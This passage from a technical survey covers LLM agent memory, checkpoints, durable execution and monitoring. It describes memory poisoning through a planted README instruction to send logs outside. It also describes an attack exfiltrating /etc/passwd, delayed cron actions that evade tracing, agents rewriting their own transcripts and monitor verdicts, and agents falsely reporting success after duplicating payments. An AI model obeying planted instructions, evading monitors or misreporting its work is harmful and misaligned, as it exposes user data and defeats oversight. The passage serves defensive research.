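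*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction removes from rules that stay in a long context but lose influence as the conversation grows. The list can't help with the second kind.

### A missing page with no fault

A page fault stops a program until the operating system has loaded an exact copy of the page. Pichay's markers imitate part of this by showing the model that a file is missing. The model can then read it again, though the file may have changed since. A summary neither restores the exact text nor stops the model when something is missing. The inbox agent had no marker for the missing instruction, and nothing stopped it from continuing.

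Liu tested whether a model's uncertainty could act as a fault signal. He removed an important fact from each of four conversations and measured how confident GPT-4o-mini was in its wording. In two of the four, it was more confident without the fact. A model can confidently recommend restaurants when a user's peanut allergy is missing from its context. The pilot was small and tested only one model, but it gives little reason for a runtime to rely on confidence to detect missing facts.

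His alternative was to replace each evicted page with a few keywords. When answering a question required an evicted page, the model requested a page 96% of the time, but it chose the right one in only 57% of those cases.

Losing text is harmless if nothing later depends on it. Mehrotra and colleagues make this precise by grouping possible histories. Two histories belong to the same group if every future request has the same correct answer after either one. With *N* groups, the agent must have access to at least

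log₂ *N* bits

of information about the past. In their example, an agent has investigated a bug in one of six ways, and all that matters now is which file to edit and which of two date formats to return. The six histories lead to four different answers, so a summary needs to preserve only two bits.

Another experiment tested whether missing information causes the errors. On steps where an agent lacked a stored value, supplying that value raised accuracy from 11.3% to 100%, while adding irrelevant text of the same length lowered it to 0%.

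A runtime usually can't count the groups in real work, because the user's later requests can't be known in advance. It can keep the full history outside the window as a precaution, as MemGPT did. Salle and colleagues tried this by saving the history to a file before each compaction and giving the agent the file's location. This didn't improve any model's scores, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the lost text. The inbox agent would have had no reason to open such a file without some sign that an instruction was missing.

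## Memory that outlasts a session

A coding agent starts each session with an empty conversation, so it loses whatever it learned in the last one unless the runtime saved that information outside the context window and loads it again. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes long-term memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. What the agent reads shapes what it does and writes next, so one bad entry can cause errors for a long time.

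Suppose a user mentions in March that a project's API tests need a local Redis database. A memory system then has several jobs:

1. *Extraction:* pick the fact out of a long session about other things.
2. *Merging:* compare it with what the system has already stored, such as an older note about the same tests.
3. *Retrieval:* find it in August, when the tests fail on a new machine.
4. *Correction:* replace it in September, when the team stops using Redis.
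5. *Deletion:* remove every copy if the user wants it gone.

### Files that the agent edits

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two sets of plain text files. Users write instructions in files named `CLAUDE.md`, and the agent writes its own notes in a separate directory for each repository. During a session, the agent decides whether a fact, such as the project's need for Redis, is worth keeping. If so, it adds the fact to an index called `MEMORY.md` or to a topic file such as `debugging.md`.

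At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its index file, MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. The agent can open topic files later with its ordinary file tools. This design has no retrieval score, so a fact in a topic file enters the context window only if the agent judges the file worth reading. To correct or delete a fact, the user or the agent edits the text.

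Codex writes its notes after the session instead. According to Mem0's *How memory works in Codex CLI*, a session must sit idle for six hours by default before Codex summarizes it in the background. One model picks out what to remember and a second merges it with existing memories. A user who corrects the Redis fact at noon and opens a new session at two o'clock may therefore still get the old version. Codex also removes secrets and prunes stale facts (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Memory Internals*).

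Both companies recommend alternatives to these notes for rules that must always hold. OpenAI's *Memories* recommends keeping such rules in AGENTS.md (Codex's instruction file) or in documentation stored with the team's code. Anthropic recommends a hook for any action the runtime must block.

### Mem0: facts in a database

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, store short facts in a database and have a model maintain them. The search relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. After each exchange between the user and the assistant, Mem0 does the following:

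1. A model reads the exchange, the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation. It outputs any facts worth storing.
2. For each new fact, Mem0 finds the ten stored facts with the most similar embeddings.
3. The model compares them and chooses one of four operations. ADD stores a new fact, UPDATE adds detail to an old one, DELETE removes an old one that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.

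In March the model should choose ADD for the Redis requirement. In September, when the user mentions that the team has dropped Redis, the old fact should appear among the ten, and the model should delete it.

A second version stores facts as links between named things, such as "API tests" and "Redis". It marks an outdated link as invalid but keeps it, so the system can still answer questions about what was true in June.

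### MemoryOS: promotion by heat

Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Memory OS of AI Agent*, designed MemoryOS for assistants that talk to the same user over a long period. Its basic unit is a page, which holds one user message, the reply and the time. The seven newest pages form a short-term queue. When the queue is full, the oldest page moves to a middle tier, which groups pages into segments by topic. A page joins a segment if this score exceeds 0.6:

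score = cos(*e*ₛ, *e*ₚ) + |*K*ₛ ∩ *K*ₚ| / |*K*ₛ ∪ *K*ₚ|

The first term is the similarity between the embeddings of the segment and the page, which is at most 1. The second is the number of keywords they share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. If the embeddings have a similarity of 0.4 and the page and segment share two of their four distinct keywords, the score is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the page joins the segment.

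Each segment also has a heat:

heat = *N* + *L* + exp(−Δ*t*/*μ*)

Here *N* is the number of times the system has retrieved the segment, *L* is the number of pages in it, and Δ*t* is the time since the last retrieval. The constant *μ* is 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The full formula gives each term a weight, but Kang and colleagues set all three weights to 1. When a segment's heat exceeds 5, a model extracts facts and personality traits from it into a long-term tier, and *L* returns to zero. If the middle tier exceeds its limit of 200 segments, MemoryOS evicts the coldest ones.

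To answer a question, MemoryOS uses the matching score to choose five segments, then takes the most similar pages from them (ten in the main test). It combines these pages with the short-term queue, the user's profile and the most relevant long-term facts.

With these weights, heat mainly measures how much the user has talked about a topic. Five pages are enough for promotion even if nobody returns to the topic, while a single page about Redis needs four retrievals. Recency can add at most 1, so a topic retrieved 20 times last year stays hotter than one with ten pages from this morning. The long-term list of facts about the user holds 100 entries and drops the oldest first, so an allergy mentioned on the first day would be among the first facts to disappear.

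| | Claude Code's notes | Mem0 | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides to store a fact | The agent, during the session | A model, after each exchange | Heat, then a model |
| What a later session receives | The start of the index, plus files the agent opens | The best-matching facts | Recent pages, matching pages, profile and facts |
| How a fact changes | Someone edits the file | The model updates or deletes it | A model revises traits; new facts push out old ones |
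| What limits growth | The limit on loading the index | Merging and deletion | A fixed size for each tier |

### Comparisons with the full conversation

A developer could instead give the model the entire history. Chhikara and colleagues tested this approach on the LoCoMo benchmark, using ten conversations averaging 26,000 tokens, with about 200 questions each. Mem0 ran on GPT-4o-mini, and a more capable model judged the answers.

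| Method | Tokens supplied per question | Median response time | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 26,031 | 9.9 s | 72.9% |
| Mem0 with links | 3,616 | 1.1 s | 68.4% |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 0.7 s | 66.9% |
| Zep, a commercial memory service | 3,911 | 1.3 s | 66.0% |
| Best plain retrieval | 512 at most | 0.8 s | 61.0% |

The full conversation was the most accurate but the slowest. It would probably cost less than the token counts suggest. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, rereading the conversation for a second question costs the same as 2,600 new tokens, not far above Mem0's 1,764. Caching doesn't help with a question asked months later, when the provider no longer has the cache. The table also leaves out the model calls that Mem0 makes after every exchange to extract and compare facts.

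Plain retrieval was also at a disadvantage. The researchers cut each conversation into chunks and gave the model only the one or two that best matched the question. Their reason for not testing more was that this would cover the whole conversation, but that is true only of their largest chunks, which held 8,192 tokens. Plain retrieval did best with two chunks of 256 tokens. Seven chunks of that size would have matched Mem0's token count and might have narrowed the six-point gap.

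Kang and colleagues compared MemoryOS only with other memory systems. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, it had an average F1 score of 36.2, against 29.1 for MemGPT, and retrieved 3,874 tokens per answer, against 16,977. F1 is a weak test of memory because it measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Chhikara and colleagues point out that "Alice is born in July" scores fairly well when the right answer is "Alice was born in March".

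The Mem0 and MemoryOS papers also disagree about which of MemGPT's F1 scores belongs to which type of question. The Mem0 paper lists 25.52 for questions about time and 9.15 for questions that combine several passages, while the MemoryOS paper has them the other way around. At least one paper has its labels wrong, so the scores aren't a reliable way to decide which system handles dates better.

Memory systems seem to help more when later work builds on earlier work. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark of tasks spanning several dependent sessions, an agent with active memory completed over 80% of tasks, while a version with only a long context completed about 45%. LoCoMo, by contrast, mostly tests whether a model can find something a speaker mentioned. Giving the model the full history, when it fits in the context window, is a strong baseline for such questions, and a million-token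 window would hold nearly 40 LoCoMo conversations.

### How stored facts go wrong

The Redis note becomes false in September, but the memory file doesn't update automatically when the project changes. If the agent adds a new note and leaves the old one, the model receives both. Anthropic warns that when two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Dates would help the model choose, but many systems don't store them reliably. In Chhikara and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's memory feature answered 21.7% of questions about time correctly, compared with 55.5% for Mem0. They attribute ChatGPT's low score to missing timestamps in most of the memories it created.

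Merging can remove a fact that is still true. Suppose Mem0 has stored that the payments tests need Redis and that the search tests do too, and then the search tests stop needing it. The two stored facts have similar embeddings, and a model given "the tests no longer need Redis" could delete the one about payments. Merging can also miss an outdated fact. If that fact isn't among the ten that Mem0 retrieves, the model can't compare it with the new one, and both stay.

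Two sessions that write to the same file can also lose each other's changes. Li and colleagues found that only Claude Code's own file-writing tool rejected an edit based on an outdated copy. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI had no such check, and neither did shell commands in any of the three. When a real model controlled the agents, they still preserved the other session's change in all 30 runs of the notes experiment.

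Retrieval fails when the question doesn't resemble the stored fact. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the answer is in a log from two sessions ago. A model can rewrite the question before the search, but this requires another model call. With plain files, the agent can miss a note because its description in the index is vague or comes after line 200.

A store that never removes anything costs more to keep and becomes harder to search. Chhikara and colleagues measured more than 600,000 tokens in Zep's store for each 26,000-token conversation, because Zep kept a full summary with every item in its graph. Mem0's store averaged 7,000 tokens. Most systems set a limit instead, but a limit only changes which facts they lose. For example, *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes settings in which Codex keeps the last 256 raw memories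 for merging.

### Notes written after reading hostile text

The agent might read a package's README that contains a planted instruction for agents to send failing test logs to an outside address. The model might ignore the instruction, or it might record it as a project convention. If it does record it, the next session loads the note without the README, and the model can't tell it from something the agent worked out for itself. A prompt injection normally lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window, but with this attack, called memory poisoning, the note keeps being loaded until someone removes it.

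Li and colleagues tested whether text planted in an agent's memory files would carry over to later sessions in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A script wrote text to the files and started new sessions. In all three products, the text reappeared in the model's input. A note in the user-level file loaded in every project, so a note planted by a hostile repository could influence work on an unrelated one. Deleting the file did not fully remove the text, because the transcript of the earlier session still contained it.

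These scripted runs show that the notes load, but not how often a model would write or obey a hostile one. In another experiment, with a more reassuring result, Li and colleagues put a false date in a note and gave agents two tasks that depended on the date, a certificate renewal and a ban on deployments. The agents did not act on the false date in any of the 30 runs, because they checked it with the `date` command. They have no similar command for checking whether a user wants logs sent to a particular address.

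A poisoned note can be likely to succeed over many sessions even if it rarely succeeds in any one of them. If the note had a 1% chance of changing the agent's behavior in each session, and sessions were independent, the chance of at least one success over 100 sessions would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure would probably be lower because sessions are probably not independent: a note that fails once may keep failing.

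An attacker can also try to make a note easy to retrieve. Li and colleagues mention entries whose text claims relevance to every task. In MemoryOS, each retrieval would add to the heat of the entry's segment, so an entry that matched many questions would soon be promoted to the long-term tier.

### Defenses and what they cost

The most direct defense is to record where each note came from. The runtime can label a note when the agent writes it, so that a later session can treat text from a README differently from the user's own words. *Agent libOS* already does this. But a coding agent gets most of its information from files, so a rule that ignored every note from an untrusted source would discard build commands along with attacks. A better rule would let the agent use such notes in its work, but never as authorization for a sensitive action. Enforcing this requires a permission check outside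 the model.

Narrower scope limits how far a bad note can spread. Claude Code keeps the agent's own notes separate for each repository, and users can write rules that load only when the agent works on particular files. *Memanto* (2026), a memory service for agents, lets a developer assign each entry to a namespace when storing it, and also timestamps entries and checks them for conflicts. With narrow scope, however, the agent has to learn the user's preferences again in every project.

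Plain files are the easiest to review, because a person can open them and read every line. Project instructions that a team keeps with its code usually go through code review. The agent's own notes don't, and Li and colleagues found no step in today's agents that requires approval before a note takes effect. Requiring approval for every note would often interrupt the user. A reviewer would also catch an instruction to upload logs more easily than a plausible but false statement about the tests.

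Keeping old versions of the memory store lets a user undo a bad merge or return to the state before the agent read a hostile page. Li and colleagues found no way to roll back notes in the agents they studied. Mem0's variant with links keeps some history by marking links invalid, but this alone doesn't restore an earlier state.

Expiry removes stale and poisoned notes even if no one notices them, but it also removes facts that are rarely needed and still true. MemoryBank, a system that lets memories fade according to a model of human forgetting, came last in Kang and colleagues' LoCoMo test, with an average F1 of 6.8. The systems differed in other ways too, so fading may not be the main reason. A gentler alternative is to have the agent recheck an old note before relying on it. The agent could easily check the Redis requirement by running the tests, but it can confirm a preference only by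 asking the user.

Versioning makes deletion harder because the history keeps what the user wants to erase. Li and colleagues note that copies can also survive in transcripts, summaries, embeddings and backups, none of which today's agents track. A system that builds memories from old sessions could extract a deleted fact again if it processes the transcript later. To delete the Redis note completely, the runtime would need a record of every summary and fact it derived from the March session, and would have to rebuild any summary that also contains facts the user wants to keep.

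## Saving, resuming and undoing an agent's work

Notes carry facts from one session to the next, but they can't restore a half-finished task. For that, the runtime needs a checkpoint, a saved state from which it can resume a run or roll it back. Suppose an agent is adding a feature to a web application. It has edited the code, started a test server, added a column to a remote database and emailed a colleague. A complete checkpoint would have to cover four things:

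- the conversation, including tool results and the agent's progress;
- the files it changed;
- the running processes, such as the test server and the data in its memory;
- the effects on outside systems, here the new column and the email.

### What common checkpoints leave out

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems and found three common kinds of checkpoint.

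Framework checkpoints save the agent's progress. LangGraph, a framework that represents an agent as a graph of steps, stores the messages, intermediate results and pending steps after each round, but not the code or the test server.

Workspace checkpoints save project files. The coding agent Cline copies the whole project into a separate Git repository after file edits and terminal commands, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code tracks fewer changes; according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), its `/rewind` command does not restore files changed only by shell commands, and it misses most edits by sub-agents. *AgentRewind* (2026) reports that if the project folder is itself a Git repository, a rewind in its own system restores the files but leaves the agent's later commits in the history.

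Sandbox checkpoints save the whole environment. E2B captures the file system and the memory of running processes, then starts a new sandbox from that copy, so a test server that was running at the checkpoint would be restored along with the files.

| Checkpoint | Conversation | Files | Processes | Outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (LangGraph) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Workspace (Cline) | Yes, if the user chooses | Project files | No | No |
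| Sandbox (E2B) | Only if stored in the sandbox | Yes | Yes | No |

Restoring only part of an agent's saved state can mislead the agent. If a Cline user restores the files but keeps the conversation, the agent may still rely on a test result for code that no longer exists. Wu and colleagues showed that such mismatches can defeat security checks even when every saved part is intact.

### Checkpoints that save only the changes

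Some agents need to go back often. In a tree search, an agent tries several solutions and returns to earlier points to start new branches. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, found that one step of such a search changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their sandbox therefore saves only the changes:

1. When the agent finishes an action, DeltaBox makes the current layer of file changes read-only and puts an empty layer on top for later edits.
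2. It duplicates the agent's process with `fork`, a Unix call, and freezes the duplicate. The two share memory until one of them changes it, so this copies very little.
3. In the background, it writes the changed memory to disk as a backup.
4. To restore the checkpoint, it ends the current process, switches back to the saved file layers and forks the frozen duplicate.

The first three steps run while the agent waits for the model. A separate process holds the connection to the model, so the request continues during the checkpoint.

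| System | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms, hidden behind the model call | 1.9 ms, or 9.3 ms from the backup |

These are averages from searches on SWE-bench tasks, each with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. At these speeds, E2B would spend about 40 seconds per search saving and restoring, while DeltaBox would delay the agent by about 0.05 seconds.

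DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores less than E2B. E2B restores a whole virtual machine, while DeltaBox restores processes inside a running one and does not checkpoint files outside the task's repository. DeltaBox also keeps frozen processes in memory. Without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, so DeltaBox can discard old frozen processes and restore from the copies on disk instead.

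*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also saves only changed files and memory. With 8 GB of data, its snapshots were 74 times faster than a full copy for data in memory and 231 times faster for data in files. Rollbacks were 4 and 67 times faster, respectively. Planarian overlaps snapshots with inference by using a lock that several tool calls can share but a snapshot must hold alone. A snapshot therefore waits for running tools to finish, and if the model responds before the snapshot is done, the next tool call waits.

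Planarian added 1% to completion time on system-administration tasks, while full snapshots added 20%. But in a tree search where each step made two model calls, full snapshots were only 9% slower than Planarian, because most of the snapshot work ran during the model calls. Operators whose agents spend a long time on inference may gain more from taking snapshots during inference than from making them smaller.

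Planarian can also undo changes to a remote database. A proxy turns each change into a single transaction that saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected. A rollback undoes the changes from newest to oldest. The proxy rejects requests it can't reverse, and the method assumes nobody else is changing the same data. In the web application example, Planarian could undo supported changes to database rows, but it couldn't unsend the email.

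A Planarian rollback leaves the conversation intact. The runtime adds a note about the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts, so the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. In a Mario game, an agent that could roll back this way scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, but in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft it scored only 1.4 times as much. Part of the gain may be a side effect of taking snapshots, which also raised scores when rollback wasn't allowed, possibly by changing the games' timing.

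### Durable execution

Checkpoints still lose whatever happened after the last one. Durable execution reduces this loss by recording every step:

1. The runtime writes each intended action to a log outside the sandbox.
2. It performs the action and records the result.
3. After a crash, a new runtime reads the log, reuses the recorded results and continues from the first step without one.

Rerunning an ordinary program with the same recorded results usually brings it back to the same point. But a model may output a different action the second time, so the log must also include the model's outputs.

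Existing frameworks differ in how much work they repeat when an agent resumes. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, skips tasks that its checkpoint lists as complete. LangGraph reruns every step after the checkpoint, including tool calls. Repeating a step is harmless if it only read a file, but not if it sent an invoice. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, a system that gives a restored agent the saved responses for actions it has already completed. This works only if the runtime saved the response before the agent was interrupted.

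### A payment with no recorded result

Suppose an agent has to pay a $500 invoice.

1. The runtime records that it is about to pay.
2. It sends the request, and the payment service transfers the money.
3. The runtime crashes before recording the result.
4. A new runtime finds a payment that has a start but no result.

The log would look the same if the crash had come just before the request went out. The runtime may therefore pay twice if it retries, or leave the invoice unpaid if it treats the payment as complete.

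An idempotency key solves this problem if the service supports it. The key is a unique label that the runtime sends with the request, and the service acts on each key at most once. The new runtime can therefore resend the request with the same key. If the first payment went through, the service returns the original result. Otherwise, it makes the payment now. The runtime must save the key before sending the first request, because a retry with a new key would count as a new payment.

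Without a key, the agent can ask the service whether the payment exists, but it may ask before the original request has arrived. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services that sometimes failed to confirm an action. When the action had already happened, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they found nothing, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs.

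Li proves that better reasoning can't fix this. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent sees what it would see if the request had been lost, so any rule that retries a lost request will also retry a sufficiently delayed one. Waiting before retrying is reliable only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried, so it is safer for the runtime to attach the key. The agents' own reports were also unreliable, since they reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

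A runtime can avoid repeating an action after a crash without establishing whether the action was completed. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a runtime at different points while it acted on a test service. One version blocked repeats of unfinished actions but couldn't check their outcome with the service after a crash. It caused no duplicates in 100 crashes that followed a completed action, but it left all 100 outcomes unresolved. The full version checked with the service and repeated no actions in 200 crash and replay tests, while each simpler version repeated 117. The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as a version with no safeguards. The tests made no live model calls, so the slowdown would be a smaller share of a real agent's time.

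A compensating action, such as a refund, is a new action that offsets an earlier one. It can repair some mistakes that a key can't.

| What happened | Resending with the same key | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| The payment succeeded, but the runtime lost the result | Returns the original result | Not needed |
| The request never arrived | Makes the payment | Nothing to refund |
| The agent paid twice without a key | Too late to help | Returns the extra money |
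| The agent paid the wrong supplier | Returns the result of the wrong payment | Works only if the supplier or service cooperates |

A refund does not undo everything the original charge caused. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged, and the charge might have caused an overdraft before the refund. For an email, the closest equivalent to a refund is a second email with a correction. The response to a refund request can also be lost, so the request needs its own idempotency key.

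Rolling back an agent can cause a second payment. If the user returns the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no memory of paying and may create a new request with a new key. Wu and colleagues produced a double payment in LangGraph through a rollback. The runtime therefore has to keep its record of outside effects when it rolls the agent back, as *Agent libOS* does.

*ACRFence* (2026) proposes using such a record to check every new call after a restore. If a call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the old response without running the call. If an important detail has changed, such as the recipient, it blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. A language model compares the calls because the agent may phrase the same request differently. The model can be wrong, so this is a weaker safeguard than a key that the service enforces.

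Recovery can also fail in ways that don't involve duplicates. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs where an action had partly taken effect, and found that about one in four continuations left a task requirement violated.

### Concurrent edits

One agent can also undo another's work by accident. Suppose both read a settings file. The first changes the port number and saves. The second changes the log level in its older copy and saves the whole file, which restores the old port number.

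A stale-read check prevents an agent from overwriting an edit made after it read the file. It compares the file's current version with the one the agent read and refuses the write if they differ. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, only Claude Code's write tool had this check. However, with a real model in control, the other edit survived in all 99 valid runs across Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The models either reread the file before writing or added their text to the end.

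This is good evidence that models usually avoid the problem, but not a guarantee. Under the method the researchers use for their other intervals, 99 successes in 99 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7%. The check adds little overhead and doesn't depend on the model's usual behavior, so it is still worth having. It should cover shell commands too.

### Stopping a task

A rollback is unsafe while an old process can still change the restored files. A background script that is still rewriting the project, for example, will soon overwrite them. Planarian stops the whole container before it rolls back.

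Stopping a single task was less reliable. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. The researchers attribute this to task identifiers that refer to a wrapper around the process rather than the process itself. Codex CLI stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them.

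A dependable stop command has to end a task's process and everything that process has started. A runtime could do this by putting each task in its own cgroup, killing every process in the group and reporting success only once the group is empty. The command still couldn't recall a request that had already left the machine.

### Trust in a restored session

When a user resumes a session, the runtime reads the saved conversation and sends it to the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did not check that the saved records were genuine. Li, Huang and colleagues found that, in all eight runs with each product, a record the user had never written reached the model as a user message.

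Adding such a record requires write access to the user's files, so a stranger could not exploit this directly. But an agent that has followed a planted instruction may already have that access. The false record could then influence a later session as if it carried the user's authority. The products did not restore the earlier session's permission mode on resume, which limits what the record could achieve. The researchers have notified the vendors.

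An integrity check would need several parts:

- *A secret key outside the agent's reach.* The runtime would use it to compute an authentication code for each record. An ordinary checksum isn't enough, because anyone who changes the record can compute a new one.
- *A link to the previous record.* If each code also covers the one before it, the runtime can detect missing or reordered records.
- *A protected note of the latest record.* Without this, someone could replace the session with an older copy whose codes are all valid.
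- *An authenticated source.* The code should cover whether a record came from the user, the model or a tool.
- *A rule for failures.* The runtime could refuse to resume, or treat the suspect records as untrusted data.

Xu's runtime uses authentication codes and links of this kind for its record of actions. Xu notes that they offer no protection against an attacker who has the key.

A genuine record can still be unsafe to use. A web page with a planted instruction would pass an authenticity check because it is a real tool result. Permissions can expire between saving and resuming, so the runtime has to check them again. When *Agent libOS* starts a new branch from a checkpoint, it drops expired permissions and limited-use ones, so an approval for one payment can't authorize a second in the new branch.

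## Logs and monitoring

An authentication code can show that nobody has altered a saved record, but it can't supply information the runtime didn't record. Someone investigating an agent's mistake also needs to know what happened outside the conversation and which input led to it.

### One tool call, seen at five layers

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked a coding agent that had been asked to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent then read `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Unix computer's accounts, and sent it to an outside server, using a command that looked like a build step. Five layers could hold a record of such a command.

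| Layer | What a record would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | The agent needs to finish a build step | Whether that is the real reason |
| Tool call | A shell command and its arguments | What the command's programs do |
| Processes | A shell that starts other programs | Why the agent wanted them |
| Files and network | A read of `/etc/passwd` and an outside connection | Whether the user asked for this |
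| Final effect | A copy of the file on the attacker's server | How it got there |

The first two layers record an agent's purpose but not its effects, while the other layers record only the effects. At the kernel level, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing malware. The runtime's log shows only that a command succeeded. To connect purpose to effects, an investigator needs evidence that a particular model output caused a particular system call.

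The model's stated reasoning is the least reliable of these records, because a hijacked model may describe the attacker's command as a build step and nothing outside the model can confirm its motive. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave reasoning out of the audit log in *Agent Flight Recorder*, noting that its form varies between models, that it can reveal private or proprietary information, and that a provider's contract may forbid storing it.

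### Tracing inside the runtime

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and labeled details. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives agent operations common names, so that one monitoring tool can read traces from different runtimes. For the build task, a runtime might record:

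1. an `invoke_agent` span that covers the whole task;
2. a `chat` span for the first model call, with the model's name and the number of tokens used;
3. an `execute_tool` span for the shell command;
4. another `chat` span for the call that passes the command's result to the model.

The monitoring company Honeycomb also requires a conversation identifier on every span, which lets it group the steps of one session.

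The conventions are still changing. Earlier versions created a separate event for each message, and according to the database company Greptime (2026), long conversations therefore produced large numbers of records that were hard to query. Newer versions put messages on the span or in a dedicated event. OpenTelemetry advises tools built for version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to the newer conventions by default, so two products that follow the conventions can produce different fields.

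Recording an event inside the runtime takes little time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, which did not use OpenTelemetry, writing an event as plain text took a median of 20 microseconds. The main limit is that a trace contains only the operations that the runtime's developers chose to report. The `execute_tool` span would cover the shell command but not the programs it started.

### Tracing from the kernel

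AgentSight collects its evidence from outside the runtime, using eBPF programs in the host's kernel:

1. It attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. These copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption.
2. It follows every new process that the agent or its descendants start, and discards events from other programs.
3. It records system calls that open files, start programs or make connections.
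4. It links these events to a model response using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether details such as filenames match.
5. A second model reads the combined trace and looks for suspicious behavior.

In the `/etc/passwd` attack, AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. The same method found a research agent that kept repeating a failed web search, and a team of six coding agents that delayed each other by locking files.

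AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. One task took 4.9% longer, so the abstract's claim of less than 3% overhead holds only for the average. Each figure comes from three runs with the tool and three without.

A delayed action can escape this method. Suppose a hijacked agent adds a malicious script to cron, the Unix service that runs programs on a schedule, and cron starts the script an hour later. The new process doesn't descend from the agent, and the model's response is past the time limit for a match.

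*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a kernel program that gives each new prompt a label, which passes to the processes that the agent starts and the files that they write. When cron later opens the script, its process picks up the label from the file. In a test of this attack, AgentLoupe traced the script's network connection back to the original model call. It also connected two separate sessions, the first of which planted an instruction in an AGENTS.md file that the second followed.

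If every program that reads a labeled file passes the label on, much of the computer's activity could soon appear to come from one prompt. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new label at each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. They also didn't run AgentSight on the two delayed attacks, so their claim that AgentSight would miss those attacks is based on its design.

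*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks labels through processes and files without reading the model's traffic, so it can show that a later program used an agent's file, but not which prompt was responsible. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden marks the parent as influenced by the child, even if no data passed between them. This keeps short-lived helpers in the trace but creates some false links.

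| Method | Links actions to a model call | Follows delayed actions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Tool calls only | No | No figure |
| AgentSight | By ancestry, time and matching text | No | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | By label | Through files and connections | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | No | Through files | 0.2–3.5% |

Kernel tracing also has blind spots. AgentLoupe has to find the right encryption function in each runtime, and it cuts off very long messages. If the agent asks a remote service to delete a record, the local kernel handles only an encrypted connection. An attacker who controls the kernel could also disable all three systems.

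### A log the agent can't rewrite

An audit log is useful in a dispute only if the agent can't change it. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode, their most permissive setting. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because it filtered out some shell syntax the attempt used. Codex CLI also keeps the verdicts of its model-based approval monitor in a file that the agent can write to.

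The log should therefore be in storage that the agent's account can't modify, behind an interface that only adds entries. A hash chain then makes later changes detectable. It links entries in the same way as the authentication codes for saved sessions, but without a secret key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which keeps its log on a separate machine from the agent, computes the hash of entry *i* as

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

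where *e*ᵢ is the content of the entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches and neither does the link from entry 41. With no key, though, someone with full control of the log could recompute every later hash, so another party has to hold a copy of a recent one.

Agent Flight Recorder publishes such hashes on a public blockchain. It groups events into batches of 100 and combines their hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. An auditor can then use about seven other hashes to confirm that an event belongs to a batch, without seeing the other events.

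Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten places in a log. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final event because no later event could reveal them. The batch hashes caught both. Only publication exposed a recorder that kept two conflicting histories, each valid on its own.

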